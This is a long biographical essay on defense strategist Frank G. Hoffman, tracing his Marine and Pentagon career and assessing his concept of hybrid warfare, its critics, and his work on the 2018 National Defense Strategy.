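# Frank G. Hoffman: Marine officer, defense official and strategist

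## Who is Frank Hoffman, and how did his career begin?

Frank G. Hoffman is a retired officer of the US Marine Corps Reserve, a defense analyst and a former Pentagon official who worked from 2011 to 2024 at the National Defense University, the Pentagon's university in Washington. Military readers know him mostly for the idea of hybrid warfare, in which one adversary combines conventional weapons, irregular tactics, terrorism and crime in the same fight. He explained it this way to Congress in *The Evolution of Hybrid Warfare and Key Challenges* (2017). He is also part of the debate on AI and war, having written since about 2017 on how artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons may affect warfare. *Francis G. Hoffman*, a biography from the university's research arm, the Institute for National Strategic Studies, lists two such articles from 2018, one with a title about whether the nature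 of war is changing.

War's nature is what makes it war: organized violence, for a political purpose, against an enemy who fights back. Its character is how people fight in a given age. On the usual view, which Hoffman held for a long time, a cavalry charge and a drone strike differ in character but share the same nature. Hoffman (2007), in *Conflict in the 21st Century*, cited the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz for the point that every age has its own conception of war. He argued that globalization had made war more dangerous but that Clausewitz's theory still applied, and he called discussions of the "changing nature of human conflict" delusional.

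The table covers his whole career. Some posts overlap, partly because he served part-time in the Reserve while doing other work, much of it also for the Marines.

| Dates | Post |
|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | Infantry officer on active duty, Second and Third Marine Divisions and the School of Infantry |
| 1986–2001 | Marine Corps Reserve; retired as a lieutenant colonel |
| About a decade, after 1986 | Manpower and force structure analyst, Headquarters Marine Corps |
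| Mid-1990s | Historian, Studies and Analysis Division, Marine Corps Combat Development Command |
| Between 1998 and 2001 | Staff of the US Commission on National Security/21st Century |
| 2001 to 2008 or 2009 | Research fellow, Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities, Quantico |
| 2009–2011 | Senior executive and adviser, Department of the Navy |
| 2011–2024 | Research fellow, Institute for National Strategic Studies, National Defense University |
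| 2014 | Special assistant to the Deputy Secretary of Defense |
| 2017–2018 | Special assistant to the Secretary of Defense |
| Since 2024 | Independent scholar |

The early dates and the 2014 post come from *Dr Frank Hoffman*, a biography from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank. The dates for the university and the later Pentagon post come from GNSI, a security institute at the University of South Florida. The Quantico and Navy rows are less certain. Policy Forum's *Frank Hoffman* ends his time at Quantico in 2008, but the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies, the think tank that set up the center there with the Marines, still described him as one of its investigators when it featured an article of his from early 2009. He entered the Senior Executive Service, the top tier of the federal civil service, in 2009, and *Frank Hoffman* (2010), a news item from April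 of that year, describes him as advising the Navy Department. The end date for the Navy job is inferred from his move to the university in June 2011.

The Marine organizations in the table are in two places. Headquarters Marine Corps, in the Washington area, is the staff that serves the Commandant, the head of the Corps. At Quantico, Virginia, the Combat Development Command decides what the Corps will need in the future, and its Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory tests new concepts and equipment. The Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities was a small research group within the laboratory.

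### Marine officer and analyst

Hoffman earned his bachelor's degree in personnel management at the Wharton School, the University of Pennsylvania's business school. While there, he trained with the Naval Reserve Officers Training Corps, which prepares college students to become Navy and Marine officers. He finished the program in 1978 as its Distinguished Military Graduate and became a second lieutenant in the Marine Corps. He later earned a master's in education from George Mason University, another in national security studies from the Naval War College, and eventually a doctorate.

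Hoffman went into the infantry. He led troops and held staff jobs in the Second and Third Marine Divisions, and he commanded a company at the School of Infantry. He also served as adjutant and personnel officer at the school and in the 4th Marine Regiment.

His biographies differ on how long this active service lasted. RUSI credits him with eight years as an infantry officer before he moved to the Reserve in 1986. The U.S. Naval Institute gives 1978 to 1983, but only for his time in the two divisions. Both can be right if he left the divisions in 1983 and spent the next three years at the School of Infantry. That is a guess, and RUSI's wording makes it slightly less likely, since it attaches the eight years to the divisions and mentions the school as an addition. Only his service record could show how he divided his time between the divisions and the school, but 1978 to 1986 is the better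 reading for his active duty as a whole, because it runs straight into the start of his Reserve service.

Sources give different totals for Hoffman's years in defense, but the totals are all consistent with a count from his commission in 1978. Porchlight Books' *Francis G Hoffman*, a bookseller's note, gives 42 years, which is the total for 2020. The Institute for National Strategic Studies gives 43, the total for 2021, and Small Wars Journal's *Frank Hoffman* gives 46, the total for 2024, the year he retired. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, gives both 46 and 43 in the same biography, evidently because somebody updated one sentence and missed the next. An author's note to Hoffman (2020), in *Still First to Fight?*, also fits this count. It says he spent much of his first 33 years in government in the Department of the Navy, and 33 years from 1978 ends in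 2011, when he left for the university.

The figure of 46 years is correct as elapsed time, but it overstates his Defense Department employment because it includes part-time Reserve duty and the years when the Potomac Institute, a private body, counted him as one of its own investigators.

Hoffman spent about ten of those years at Headquarters Marine Corps, working on force structure and manpower. Force structure is the number and size of the units a service keeps, such as infantry battalions, artillery batteries and aircraft squadrons. Manpower is the supply of people to fill them, by rank and specialty. Since Congress limits the number of Marines, the Corps has to take the posts for a new unit from existing ones. If the Commandant wants a drone company of 150, the analyst has to find 150 posts elsewhere, estimate how long the specialists take to recruit and train, add extra people to cover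 those in school or between postings, and explain what the Corps can no longer do without the unit it gave up. An officer who does this for a decade gets used to seeing new technology as a question about people and organizations.

Hoffman continued to work on force design. In *Envisioning Strategic Options*, Hoffman and Garrett (2014) compared alternative designs for the Marine Corps, each with a different balance between capability and size, and tied the comparison to a forecast of the conditions in which the force would have to fight.

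### Decisive Force

Hoffman also found the subject of his first book through staff work. In early 1992 General Colin Powell, who was the country's senior officer as Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, issued a National Military Strategy. It included a concept called Decisive Force, which meant assembling the forces needed and then overwhelming the opponent quickly. Hoffman, then a Pentagon action officer, helped prepare the Marine Corps' comments on the draft. In *Decisive Force*, Hoffman (1994) recalled that the draft had used the phrase "overwhelming force" and that the Joint Staff and other Pentagon offices argued over it before settling on the milder "decisive".

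He wrote that study at the Naval War College between November 1993 and March 1994, while a major in the Reserve, and interviewed Powell for it. The 1996 book has the same title without the question mark. *Decisive Force*, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's short description of the book, shows that it covers the same subject and also draws on four recent conflicts.

The argument begins with the historian Russell Weigley's account of an American way of war, in which the country uses its wealth and industry to wear enemies down with firepower and mass. Hoffman thought a new version had developed since Vietnam. Officers came out of that war resolved never to fight another like it. After the bombing of the Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger turned that resolve into a set of tests. The United States should use force only for vital interests, after other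 means had failed, with the support of Congress and the public, and with a clear intention of winning. Panama in 1989 and the Gulf War in 1991 then seemed to confirm that the tests were right.

Hoffman asked the same four questions about Vietnam, Lebanon, Panama and the Gulf War: what the objectives were, how leaders used or limited force, how civilian and military leaders dealt with each other, and how far the public backed them. He wanted to know which lessons the military had absorbed from each war, rather than which lessons were correct, and he judged the absorbed lessons oversimplified at best and wrong at worst.

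Even so, he thought Powell's concept was useful as declared policy, because it supported deterrence and made leaders think before they sent troops. He did not see it as a direct challenge to civilian control, although he believed relations between officers and civilians were in a "subliminal crisis". He shared the worry of Les Aspin, a leading Democrat on defense, that the success of the Gulf War was creating an all-or-nothing attitude among officers. But when he checked the new manuals, he found that the Joint Staff, the Army and the Air Force had each written a chapter on operations other than war.

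His main objection was that the concept did not suit every kind of conflict. Counterinsurgency may call for restraint and persistence, which were principles of the military's own doctrine for small conflicts and which conflict directly with speed and mass. When Hoffman asked about the first intervention in Somalia, Powell answered that the principle "did not apply" there because "it was not a war". That comes close to conceding Hoffman's point, since a rule that applies only to what the general considers a war is of limited use as an overarching strategy. Hoffman expected the coming conflicts to look like Beirut, Panama and Somalia. In his conclusions he warned that the next decade or two would test America's capacity to handle "ambiguous and hybrid forms of political warfare", more than ten years before he became closely associated with the word "hybrid".

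The case is weaker where it relies on culture. Hoffman traces the preference for big, decisive wars to American strategic culture, but he describes his own service, the Marine Corps, as the most comfortable with small, political ones, citing the *Small Wars Manual* it published in 1940 and reissued in 1987. If one American service can have the opposite habit, the explanation may lie more in each service's history and interests than in national culture. His broader finding still holds because it concerns how armed forces draw lessons from experience, a problem that continued to interest him.

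### The Hart-Rudman Commission

He then moved from past wars to future ones. In 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen chartered the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, commonly called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its co-chairmen, former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hart-Rudman Calls for Homeland Defense*, it issued three reports: in September 1999 on the threats of the next 25 years, in April 2000 on a strategy to meet them, and in January 2001 on how to rebuild the government to carry it out.

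Hoffman served on the staff. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, he specialized in forecasting the military and security environment and was the principal analyst for the assessments of homeland security and future military conflict. The charter required the forecasters to allow for unlikely "wild card" events, such as technological breakthroughs.

Hoffman's subject, homeland security, became central to the commission's findings. *Road Map for National Security* (2001), by the U.S. Commission on National Security/21st Century, concluded that a direct attack on Americans on American soil was likely within 25 years and that the government had no coherent structure for dealing with one. Nearly two dozen departments and agencies shared the job. The report proposed a National Homeland Security Agency, built on the Federal Emergency Management Agency, that would take over the Coast Guard, the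 Customs Service and the Border Patrol and have a director of Cabinet rank. It also recommended making homeland security a primary mission of the National Guard.

They also argued that the failings of American research and education threatened the country more than any conventional war they could imagine, and called for doubling federal research spending by 2010. They wrote that laws, regulations and oversight hampered the Pentagon's weapons buying so badly that it could not recognize or seize major innovations.

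The attacks of September 11, 2001, came a little over seven months after this report. It is hard to say how much of the foresight was Hoffman's. He led the analysis on the two subjects that mattered most here, but the published conclusions are those of the fourteen commissioners, who agreed on the recommendations by consensus.

The post is probably the political appointment in the Clinton administration that RUSI credits him with, since the commission's charter made its study staff Defense Department appointees whom the Secretary selected. The Institute for National Strategic Studies says he served on two congressional commissions but names neither. Hart-Rudman is presumably one of them, even though Cohen chartered it. RUSI refers only to "a variety of Commissions" and the Naval Institute names only Hart-Rudman, so none of these three biographies identifies the second.

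The Hart-Rudman Commission's mandate ended at the end of July 2001. That summer, Hoffman retired from the Reserve, where his last post was in the Commandant's Strategic Initiatives Group, and went to work at Quantico.

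## What did he do at Quantico, and what did he mean by hybrid warfare?

At Quantico, Hoffman was a research fellow at the Center for Emerging Threats and Opportunities, where he assessed the future threats facing the Marines and drafted concept papers. These papers describe how the force might fight under future conditions, and the Warfighting Laboratory can then try out the ideas in exercises. The center opened in 2001 with backing from the Senate Armed Services Committee, and its staff also worked on immediate problems such as snipers and roadside bombs.

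*Future Threats and Strategic Thinking* (Hoffman, 2011) describes the assignment that led to the concept of hybrid warfare. Marines at Quantico had to define how the character of conflict was changing after September 11, and what the change meant for Marines in the field. They wanted to update a 1990s forecast by General Charles Krulak, then the Commandant. Krulak had predicted that enemies would refuse to fight another Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign in which American forces routed Iraq's army in open country. Instead, they would try to draw the United States into "the stepchild of Chechnya", a war like the one in which Chechen fighters had used their own cities to hold off the Russian army.

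Hoffman left the center in 2008 or 2009. A paper he published in April 2009 still lists him there, which makes 2009 more likely, although an author's note can be out of date. He had earlier worked for two national commissions, Hart-Rudman and, according to the note in his 2007 monograph, one on the roles and missions of the armed services.

### How the idea developed

In March 2005 the Pentagon issued a new National Defense Strategy, in which the Secretary of Defense sets the department's priorities. It sorted threats into four types. Traditional threats came from states with regular forces, irregular ones from opponents using unconventional methods, catastrophic ones from weapons of mass destruction, and disruptive ones from breakthrough technology. Hoffman thought this much better than planning only for conventional war, but he objected that planners treated the four types as separate.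 He thought a capable enemy would use more than one, and the strategy itself warned that opponents might combine them.

James Mattis, then a lieutenant general and later Secretary of Defense, used the term "hybrid warfare" at a public forum in September 2005. That November, he and Hoffman published an article on it in *Proceedings*, the Naval Institute's magazine. They argued that Washington had become too fond of technology and had forgotten that the enemy can think. They wrote that social, political and technical change could alter how people fight but not the nature of war. They called the new mixture an "unprecedented synthesis", a phrase that Air & Space Forces Magazine later highlighted. Hoffman went on to claim less novelty for the mixture.

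In 2006 he used another name, "complex irregular warfare", in an article for the journal *Orbis*. In its abstract, the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Complex Irregular Warfare* (2006), Hoffman called the Pentagon's program at the time of September 11 irrelevant to the threats the country now faced. That program favored missile defense, space systems, precision weapons and information technology.

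Hoffman gave his full account of hybrid warfare in the monograph *Conflict in the 21st Century*, published in December 2007. He defined hybrid wars as ones that include conventional capabilities, irregular tactics and formations, terrorist acts (among them indiscriminate violence and coercion) and criminal disorder. Either a state or an armed group can wage one. Separate units or a single unit may carry out these activities, but they are directed and coordinated within the main battle area so that each makes the others more effective. Crime contributes by funding the force and helping to break down order in the country under attack.

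This coordination separates hybrid warfare from an older idea, compound war, which the historian Thomas Huber had developed. In a compound war, regular and irregular forces serve the same strategy but mostly fight apart. When Napoleon occupied Spain, British regulars contested the main cities while Spanish guerrillas raided French supply lines. Hoffman went through Huber's cases and found coordination only at the level of strategy. In a hybrid war, the two kinds of fighting merge in the same place, and the irregular fighting is meant to win outright, rather than only to tie down the enemy or prolong the war.

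By April 2009 he was applying the idea to the defense budget, in his paper *Hybrid Threats* for the National Defense University's Strategic Forum series. Many people in Washington were arguing over whether to prepare for more wars like Iraq and Afghanistan or for a conventional war against a major state. Others wanted to train the same troops for everything, or to divide the missions among the services. Hoffman thought the choice between preparing for guerrillas and preparing for tank armies was false, because a single enemy could present both problems. He concluded that hybrid threats posed the greatest operational risk in the near to middle term and should guide the design of the force.

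Risk here combines how often something happens with how bad it is. Hoffman expected hybrid opponents to be more common than great-power ones and deadlier than ordinary guerrillas. In his 2011 article he accepted that the country therefore needed general-purpose ground forces able to handle the whole range of conflicts. He put the requirement at about 18 Army and National Guard divisions and four Marine divisions, and admitted that paying for them and training them would be daunting. The argument depends heavily on his forecast that hybrid fights would become more frequent. A handful of historical cases can show that hybrid opponents exist, but not that they are becoming more common.

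Hoffman later tightened the definition. He published the new wording in an *Armed Forces Journal* article in October 2009 and gave it to a House subcommittee in February 2013. In his written statement, *Future Hybrid Threats*, Hoffman (2012) described a hybrid opponent as one that pursues political ends with a "fused mix" of the four elements from the 2007 definition, using them together and adapting as it fights. (The cover has the wrong year, since the statement cites a magazine article from May 2012.) In 2007 he had written that enemies would use all forms of war "perhaps simultaneously". The newer version required simultaneous use and deliberate fusion, as he pointed out in a footnote to the statement that cites the 2009 article. An enemy that fought a conventional campaign one year and an insurgency the next would no longer qualify. His later articles present the tighter wording as the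 original.

The Army had meanwhile adopted a definition based on who is fighting: regular forces, irregular forces and criminals who cooperate for mutual benefit. Hoffman's is based on what the enemy does, so a single well-armed militia could meet it. The difference affects planning, because a commander might defeat a coalition by splitting the partners from each other, but a single organization has no partners to split.

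He told the subcommittee that Iran was the most obvious real case. He described a layered defense, with Revolutionary Guard units training to fight as dispersed guerrillas armed with modern anti-tank and anti-helicopter weapons, in exercises involving more than 20,000 troops. He was more careful about Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia, which had mixed regular and irregular forces, because he judged that the conventional attack had decided the outcome.

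### Hezbollah against Israel, 2006

His main example was the war in southern Lebanon in summer 2006 between Israel and Hezbollah, the Iran-backed Lebanese political movement and armed group. Government Executive's *Hybrid Wars* (2008) reported that General George Casey, the U.S. Army's chief of staff, described about 3,000 Hezbollah fighters among the population and some 30,000 Israeli troops attacking them.

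Hezbollah fought in small, dispersed cells from prepared positions in villages, close to civilians, with weapons and ammunition already in place. These are guerrilla tactics, but as Hoffman recounted in the monograph, the cells also had weapons people associate with a state's army. Their Russian-built Kornet missiles could reach a tank three miles away and had thermal sights to find it. Anti-tank missiles caused an estimated 40 percent of Israeli military deaths. Hezbollah also used anti-ship cruise missiles, launched a few armed drones and listened in on Israeli soldiers' cell phone calls. It fired more than 4,100 rockets into Israel between July 12 and August 13, including 250 on the last day. Most were inaccurate, but they forced the evacuation of many northern towns and kept the war on television.

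The combination created a problem that neither part would have created alone. A conventional army with missiles like these would have been a clear target for Israeli aircraft, and village guerrillas without them could not have stopped a column of modern tanks.

Hoffman thought Hezbollah came out ahead in the contest over perceptions because it had survived and Israel had failed to rout it. He also blamed Israeli mistakes, including poor intelligence and a decision to strike without a full strategic plan. He did not claim that Hezbollah had won militarily. Israel killed perhaps 500 to 600 of its fighters and lost about a quarter as many soldiers, and Hezbollah used up or lost much of its rocket force. Its leader, Hassan Nasrallah, later admitted he would not have ordered the raid that started the war if he had known how Israel would respond.

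The Hezbollah case supports Hoffman's idea that guerrilla tactics would be combined with advanced weapons, which he had published the year before the war. It supports the rest of his definition less well. The rockets fired at towns can count as terrorism, but crime plays almost no part in his account of the fighting. Hezbollah also had a combination of advantages that few armed groups can count on. It had Iranian weapons and training, and Hoffman thought its real edge was the chance to prepare its ground and tactics for one known enemy.

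### Who coined the term?

Hoffman did not coin the term "hybrid warfare," though some press accounts say he did, including an article on future weapons that CNAS, a Washington think tank, excerpted on its website. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Hybrid Warfare* (2025) more accurately calls his writing instrumental in popularizing the term.

Hoffman traced the first use of the term to Robert Walker's 1998 master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, which described the Marines' own expeditionary units as "a hybrid force for Hybrid Wars". In his House testimony, Hoffman named William Nemeth, a Marine officer who wrote a thesis on Chechnya at the same school in 2002, as the earliest scholar of the subject. Hoffman himself had used the word "hybrid" in 1994, but for forms of political warfare and without a theory behind it. Marine officers were therefore already using the term before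 2005. Hoffman and Mattis gave it a wide audience, and Hoffman then wrote the definition that others quoted and disputed.

### Objections and replies

One complaint is that the term is too vague to be useful, and Congress's auditors found evidence to support it. At the request of House subcommittee members, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) asked officials across the Pentagon what they meant by hybrid warfare. *Hybrid Warfare* (2010) reported that the department had no official definition and did not plan to create one, because it did not consider hybrid warfare a new form of war. Most of the organizations GAO consulted also feared that any definition would leave something out.

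The services disagreed as well. Air Force officials described hybrid warfare as a more potent and complex form of irregular warfare, while Navy officials treated it as another name for the full spectrum of conflict. Special Operations Command did not use the term. The Air Force considered the war in Georgia hybrid, but the Army and Special Operations Command called it conventional. Five years after the idea had come out of Quantico, even the Marine officials thought existing doctrine covered hybrid warfare. GAO found the word "hybrid" only twice in the Pentagon's 2010 Quadrennial Defense Review, its main review of strategy and forces, so Hoffman exaggerated when he later wrote that the review referred to hybrid threats frequently.

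Hoffman replied that competing definitions added to the debate and that the usual alternative, "asymmetric", was worse. He told the House that calling an enemy "asymmetric" shows only that the enemy is doing something different from the United States, not what the enemy is doing. That criticism is fair, but it does not make "hybrid" precise. If officials cannot agree whether a war they have all studied is hybrid, the label will not help them much in choosing what to buy or how to train.

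Historians also object that armies have always mixed methods. Hoffman largely agreed, writing in 2011 that the theory was neither original nor historically unique. His group at Quantico had looked at the Irish rebels of 1919–1920, the Afghan mujahideen, the Chechens and the Balkan wars, and had found conventional and irregular tactics, terrorism and crime in all of them. They did not find the same degree of coordination or the same exploitation of information, so he classed these fighters as early prototypes. He added that well-trained conventional forces usually beat hybrid opponents, though with heavier losses than they expect. This leaves the more modest claim that modern weapons and communications have made an old practice more dangerous.

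After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, NATO officials and many commentators began to use "hybrid" for almost any mixture of pressure, including propaganda, cyberattacks and economic coercion. Hoffman (2015), in *The Contemporary Spectrum of Conflict*, replied that activities short of violence belong in a separate category, the gray zone. He placed hybrid war, which involves fighting, in the middle of the spectrum, above irregular war and below limited conventional war. Eastern Ukraine, where more than 7,000 people had died, was therefore not a gray zone conflict. He was less consistent about Crimea. In 2015 he described Russia's methods there as "more indirect and hybrid", but Hoffman (2018), in *Examining Complex Forms of Conflict*, called them "inherently conventional", with better agility and some illegal methods added.

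Hoffman was partly responsible for the stretching of the term. His 2007 monograph borrowed the idea of combinations from *Unrestricted Warfare*, in which two Chinese colonels extended war to finance and trade, and it argued that perception could matter more than battlefield results. In 2015 he acknowledged that the theory's Russian and Chinese sources made the wider reading understandable. *Blurred Lines* (Stoker and Whiteside, 2020) rejected both gray-zone conflict and hybrid war as failures of American strategic thinking. Hoffman had already conceded part of this criticism in 2018, when he wrote that existing definitions of the gray zone hid more than they revealed and offered a narrower one, limited to covert or illegal acts below the threshold of organized violence.

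In August 2025 he and Phil Wasielewski of the Foreign Policy Research Institute discussed the origins of hybrid warfare and debated how valid the term and the concept still were. Lyubarsky (2026) raised a new objection in *Russia has moved past ‘hybrid war.’ Why hasn’t Washington?*, arguing that Moscow's operations had become more brazen and relied more on physical force, and that the United States should follow Europe in adapting. After a Russian drone hit a cargo plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August, NATO's secretary general called it a "hybrid attack". Kasparov (2026), in *Russia Is at War With the West. Don’t Call It ‘Hybrid.’*, considered this a way to avoid the word "war".

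Kasparov defines hybrid war as a set of non-kinetic actions, which is nearly the reverse of what Hoffman meant. His criticism therefore applies to the term's later meaning and mostly not to Hoffman's 2007 concept. The Leipzig attack would not be hybrid warfare in Hoffman's sense, since nobody was combining guerrilla tactics with conventional weapons in a battle. It is closer to terrorism, which includes political violence by clandestine agents against noncombatants under the legal definition Hoffman cited in 2015.

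### Checking new ideas against old wars

Hoffman criticized other people's claims of novelty as strongly as historians criticized his. According to a theory popular in the 2000s, war had passed through distinct generations since 1648, and in the fourth, armed groups would defeat weakening states by attacking their political will. Hoffman agreed that the line between war and peace was blurring, but he found elements of "fourth generation" warfare in Roman times, the Crusades and Britain's colonial campaigns. He also asked why the theory left out T. E. Lawrence's campaign with the Arabs in the First World War, which fell in the supposed second generation. He concluded that the change was "a shift in degree rather than kind".

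He knew that history was a limited guide to future wars. In *How Marines are preparing for hybrid wars* (Armed Forces Journal, 2006), he borrowed a comparison from the British historian Michael Howard, who likened military planners in a long peace to sailors navigating by dead reckoning. Planners estimate their position from small wars and technical advances, and find out late whether they were right. Hoffman later approached autonomous weapons in the same way, asking what they change about how people fight and whether earlier wars support the claim.

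## What did he do in the Pentagon and at the National Defense University?

Hoffman left Quantico in July 2009 and joined the Department of the Navy, which is led by civilians and oversees the Navy and the Marine Corps. He was Deputy Director of its Office of Program Appraisal from August 2009 to June 2011, according to the biography in the record of his 2017 testimony to Congress.

The office worked directly for the Secretary of the Navy, then Ray Mabus. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), its purpose was to help the Secretary ensure that Navy and Marine programs were the best means of achieving the department's objectives. For example, if the Marines planned to land more troops from the sea while the Navy planned to buy fewer of the ships that carry them, each service could defend its own plan, but the Secretary would need someone to point out the conflict.

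Mabus signed a new list of the office's duties in the month Hoffman arrived. The Department of the Navy's *Assignment of Responsibilities and Authorities in the Office of the Secretary* (2009) required the director to advise the Secretary and Under Secretary on whether the department's programs worked and fitted together, assess how the Secretary's staff prepared decisions, track what happened afterward, and coordinate outside advisers such as the Secretary of the Navy Advisory Panel. Other officials ran weapons buying and the budget, so the office's influence depended on whether the department's leaders took its advice. Hoffman's biographies do not describe his share of this work.

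In October 2009 he entered the Senior Executive Service, which Congress created in 1978 to give agencies a common pool of senior managers ranking just below the president's appointees. Most members are career officials who compete for their posts. The rest are mainly political appointees, whom an administration can remove at will. The law limits these appointees to 10 percent of the service. The Institute for National Strategic Studies says Hoffman was "selected and confirmed" in 2009, but the Senate does not vote on members of the service, so the approval must have come from within the executive branch.

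Hoffman's biographies count the Navy job as one of two political appointments but differ on the other. The 2017 biography lists two appointments across three administrations, those of Clinton, Bush and Obama. RUSI names only Clinton and Obama, while the institute places the two appointments at the Navy and the Defense Department. These accounts are consistent if the other appointment was his Defense Department post on the staff of the Hart-Rudman Commission, which continued through the first six months of George W. Bush's presidency. A separate job under Bush is unlikely, because Hoffman spent almost all of Bush's presidency at Quantico.

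GNSI's *Francis Hoffman, PhD* seems to count his later job under Defense Secretary James Mattis as the second appointment. The 2017 biography cannot be referring to that job, because it describes the Navy post as his most recent.

### Research at the university

In June 2011 Hoffman moved to the Institute for National Strategic Studies (INSS), whose researchers study security problems for the Pentagon and the joint commands, which combine forces from several services. The institute publishes papers and books, and its fellows also write and speak elsewhere. In early 2025, for example, INSS (2025) reported that one fellow discussed strategy toward Russia at a Washington think tank and another published in a defense journal.

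Fellows do this in their own names, not on the government's behalf. Hoffman's author's note at Small Wars Journal, *Frank Hoffman*, carries the usual disclaimer that his articles reflect his own positions, not the Defense Department's. Department employees generally need a security review before publishing on military matters, but passing it does not make an article official policy.

In May 2014, Hoffman opposed a proposal before Congress for a commission on the Army's structure. Federal News Network's *Frank Hoffman, Institute for Strategic Studies, National Defense University* (2014) reported his view that it would be a big step backwards in making the Army more affordable. Congress created a commission on the Army's future that December.

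His research covered national and defense strategy, future war, military innovation and joint concepts, which are the equivalent for all the services of his Quantico papers for the Marines. He wrote about American grand strategy, reform of the National Security Council and the use of scenarios in planning. His work on how armed forces learn during wars contributed to his doctorate and the book *Mars Adapting*. The Naval Institute named him its Author of the Year in 2016, according to a later conference biography, *Francis Hoffman, Ph.D*.

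Hoffman testified to the House in 2017 that his research on conflict below the level of war supported both the intelligence agencies and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He wanted to replace the vague phrase "gray zone" with "measures short of armed conflict", a term he adapted from George Kennan, the diplomat who devised the Cold War policy of containment.

Hoffman's example was Ukraine, which he said Russia tried to control from 2010 to 2014 through tariffs, corruption, subversion and disinformation. When that failed, President Vladimir Putin turned to force, seizing Crimea and sending troops and weapons into the east. Hoffman thought 15 years of irregular warfare had prepared the United States for the violent stage, but not for the earlier one. He asked whether the National Security Council, the State Department, the CIA or the regional military commanders should design the American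 response, but did not answer the question.

### A theory of success

Hoffman's best-known strategy paper from these years is probably "The Missing Element in Crafting National Strategy", published in *Joint Force Quarterly* in 2020. The missing element is a theory of success, an explanation of how and why a strategy will solve the problem it addresses. He restated the case in *The Art of Statecraft in an Age of Strategic Failure* (Hoffman, 2026), a review of a book by the British analyst Jack Watling.

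American officers learn to describe strategy in terms of ends (goals), ways (methods) and means (resources). A plan can include all three and still lack a reason to expect the method to achieve the goal. For example, a government might decide to bomb a rival's factories to make it give up a weapons program. The end is disarmament, the way is bombing and the means are aircraft. A theory of success has to explain why the rival's leaders would then give up the program rather than rebuild it underground. Once planners have written down that explanation, other people can check it against intelligence and history, and notice early if events contradict it.

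Hoffman relied partly on Jeff Meiser, a former colleague at the university, who argued that defining strategy as a "theory of success" exposes hidden assumptions and forces strategists to explain how their actions will cause the result they want. Hoffman prefers the term to "theory of victory", which other scholars use, because "victory" implies defeating someone and draws attention to military force. Planners looking for a victory may never consider whether trade, alliances or a negotiated settlement could get the state what it wants.

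He also teaches that planners should work through several possible futures, because the opponent has choices too and may not react as the plan requires. They should judge the risks rigorously and keep revisiting their assumptions as new information arrives.

This is good advice, but a government can have a clear theory of success that is wrong. Hoffman included the need for a logical theory among the possible lessons of the 2026 American war against Iran, in which he thought Washington had failed to achieve its stated objectives. The bad result does not show whether officials lacked a theory or believed a false one. If they lacked one, they should have written one down. If they believed a false one, they needed better intelligence about Iran or more willingness to hear objections. His advice about alternative futures and assumptions helps with a false theory, but only if leaders are prepared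 to change a plan they like.

### Special assistant in the Pentagon

While at the university, Hoffman worked twice for the Pentagon's top leaders. According to RUSI, he was a special assistant in 2014 to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, the department's second-ranking official. RUSI doesn't name the deputy, and two people held the job that year. Christine Fox was acting deputy from December 2013 to May 2014, according to CNA's *Oi Symposium Speaker Biographies*, and Robert Work succeeded her.

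Work is the more likely of the two. He became Under Secretary of the Navy in May 2009, according to CHIPS Magazine's *Interview with the Under Secretary of the Navy Robert O. Work* (2011), and held that post throughout Hoffman's two years in an office that advised the Under Secretary. Work then ran CNAS, the think tank that published Hoffman and Garrett's study of Marine Corps designs in March 2014. This evidence is circumstantial, and Hoffman could have worked for Fox or for both of them.

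Deputy Secretary Work became the Pentagon's leading advocate of AI and autonomous systems, which were central to his "Third Offset" plan for keeping America's military advantage over China and Russia. If Hoffman was on Work's staff in 2014, he saw the beginning of that effort about three years before he started writing on the subject.

He was probably on loan from the university for the 2014 job. His biography in the 2017 House record does not mention that job and lists him at the university continuously from 2011.

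Hoffman's second spell in the Pentagon was under Mattis, his co-author on the 2005 article about hybrid warfare. Mattis became Secretary of Defense in January 2017. Hoffman was still testifying as a university fellow that March, so he probably joined Mattis's staff later in the year. GNSI lists him as Special Assistant for Strategic Matters from 2017 to 2018. His main known task was working on the new National Defense Strategy.

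### The 2018 National Defense Strategy

The Pentagon issued the strategy in January 2018 as a classified document with a short public summary. In the summary, Mattis's department named competition between states, rather than terrorism, as the main concern for American security, and made long-term competition with China and Russia its top priority. Wars against insurgents and terrorists had taken up much of its attention for more than 15 years.

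The summary listed AI, autonomy, robotics, hypersonic weapons and biotechnology among the technologies the United States would need to win future wars. Much of this technology was coming from private companies, so rivals could buy it too. The summary predicted that new commercial technology would change society and, eventually, the character of war, though it did not predict a change in war's nature.

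The department planned to modernize eight areas, including advanced autonomous systems. It promised to invest broadly in military uses of autonomy, AI and machine learning, and to adopt commercial breakthroughs quickly. The public summary did not address how much control over the use of force people should give machines.

Hoffman's biographies say only that he worked on the strategy or contributed to it, which is not enough to attribute any passage to him. Elbridge Colby, then a deputy assistant secretary of defense, led its development.

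Hoffman's House testimony from the previous March does not settle his role either. He had told the committee that America was competing with "major revisionist powers" and described their use of measures short of armed conflict. The summary uses very similar language on both points, but its drafters took "revisionist powers" from the White House's National Security Strategy of December 2017, and "short of armed conflict" was already a common phrase in military writing.

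The testimony shows that he agreed with the strategy's main argument before he joined Mattis. He expected Russia, with its declining economy and population, to keep using ambiguous methods. China's power was growing, and he thought a physical confrontation with it was becoming more likely, though not inevitable. This was a change from 2009, when he had considered hybrid threats the greatest operational risk. He told the committee that he and Mattis had been wrong to expect a world with a single dominant power, in which other states would avoid high-end conventional war and rely on proxy forces.

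Hoffman also holds the Defense Department's Distinguished Civilian Service Medal, awarded by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The medal does not appear in his March 2017 biography but does appear in later ones, so he may have received it for his work under Mattis.

### Return to research and retirement

Back at the university, he continued to work on competition between major powers. For the institute's *Strategic Assessment 2020*, he wrote a chapter on competing strategies for China and co-wrote another with Thomas Lynch on how great-power competition works.

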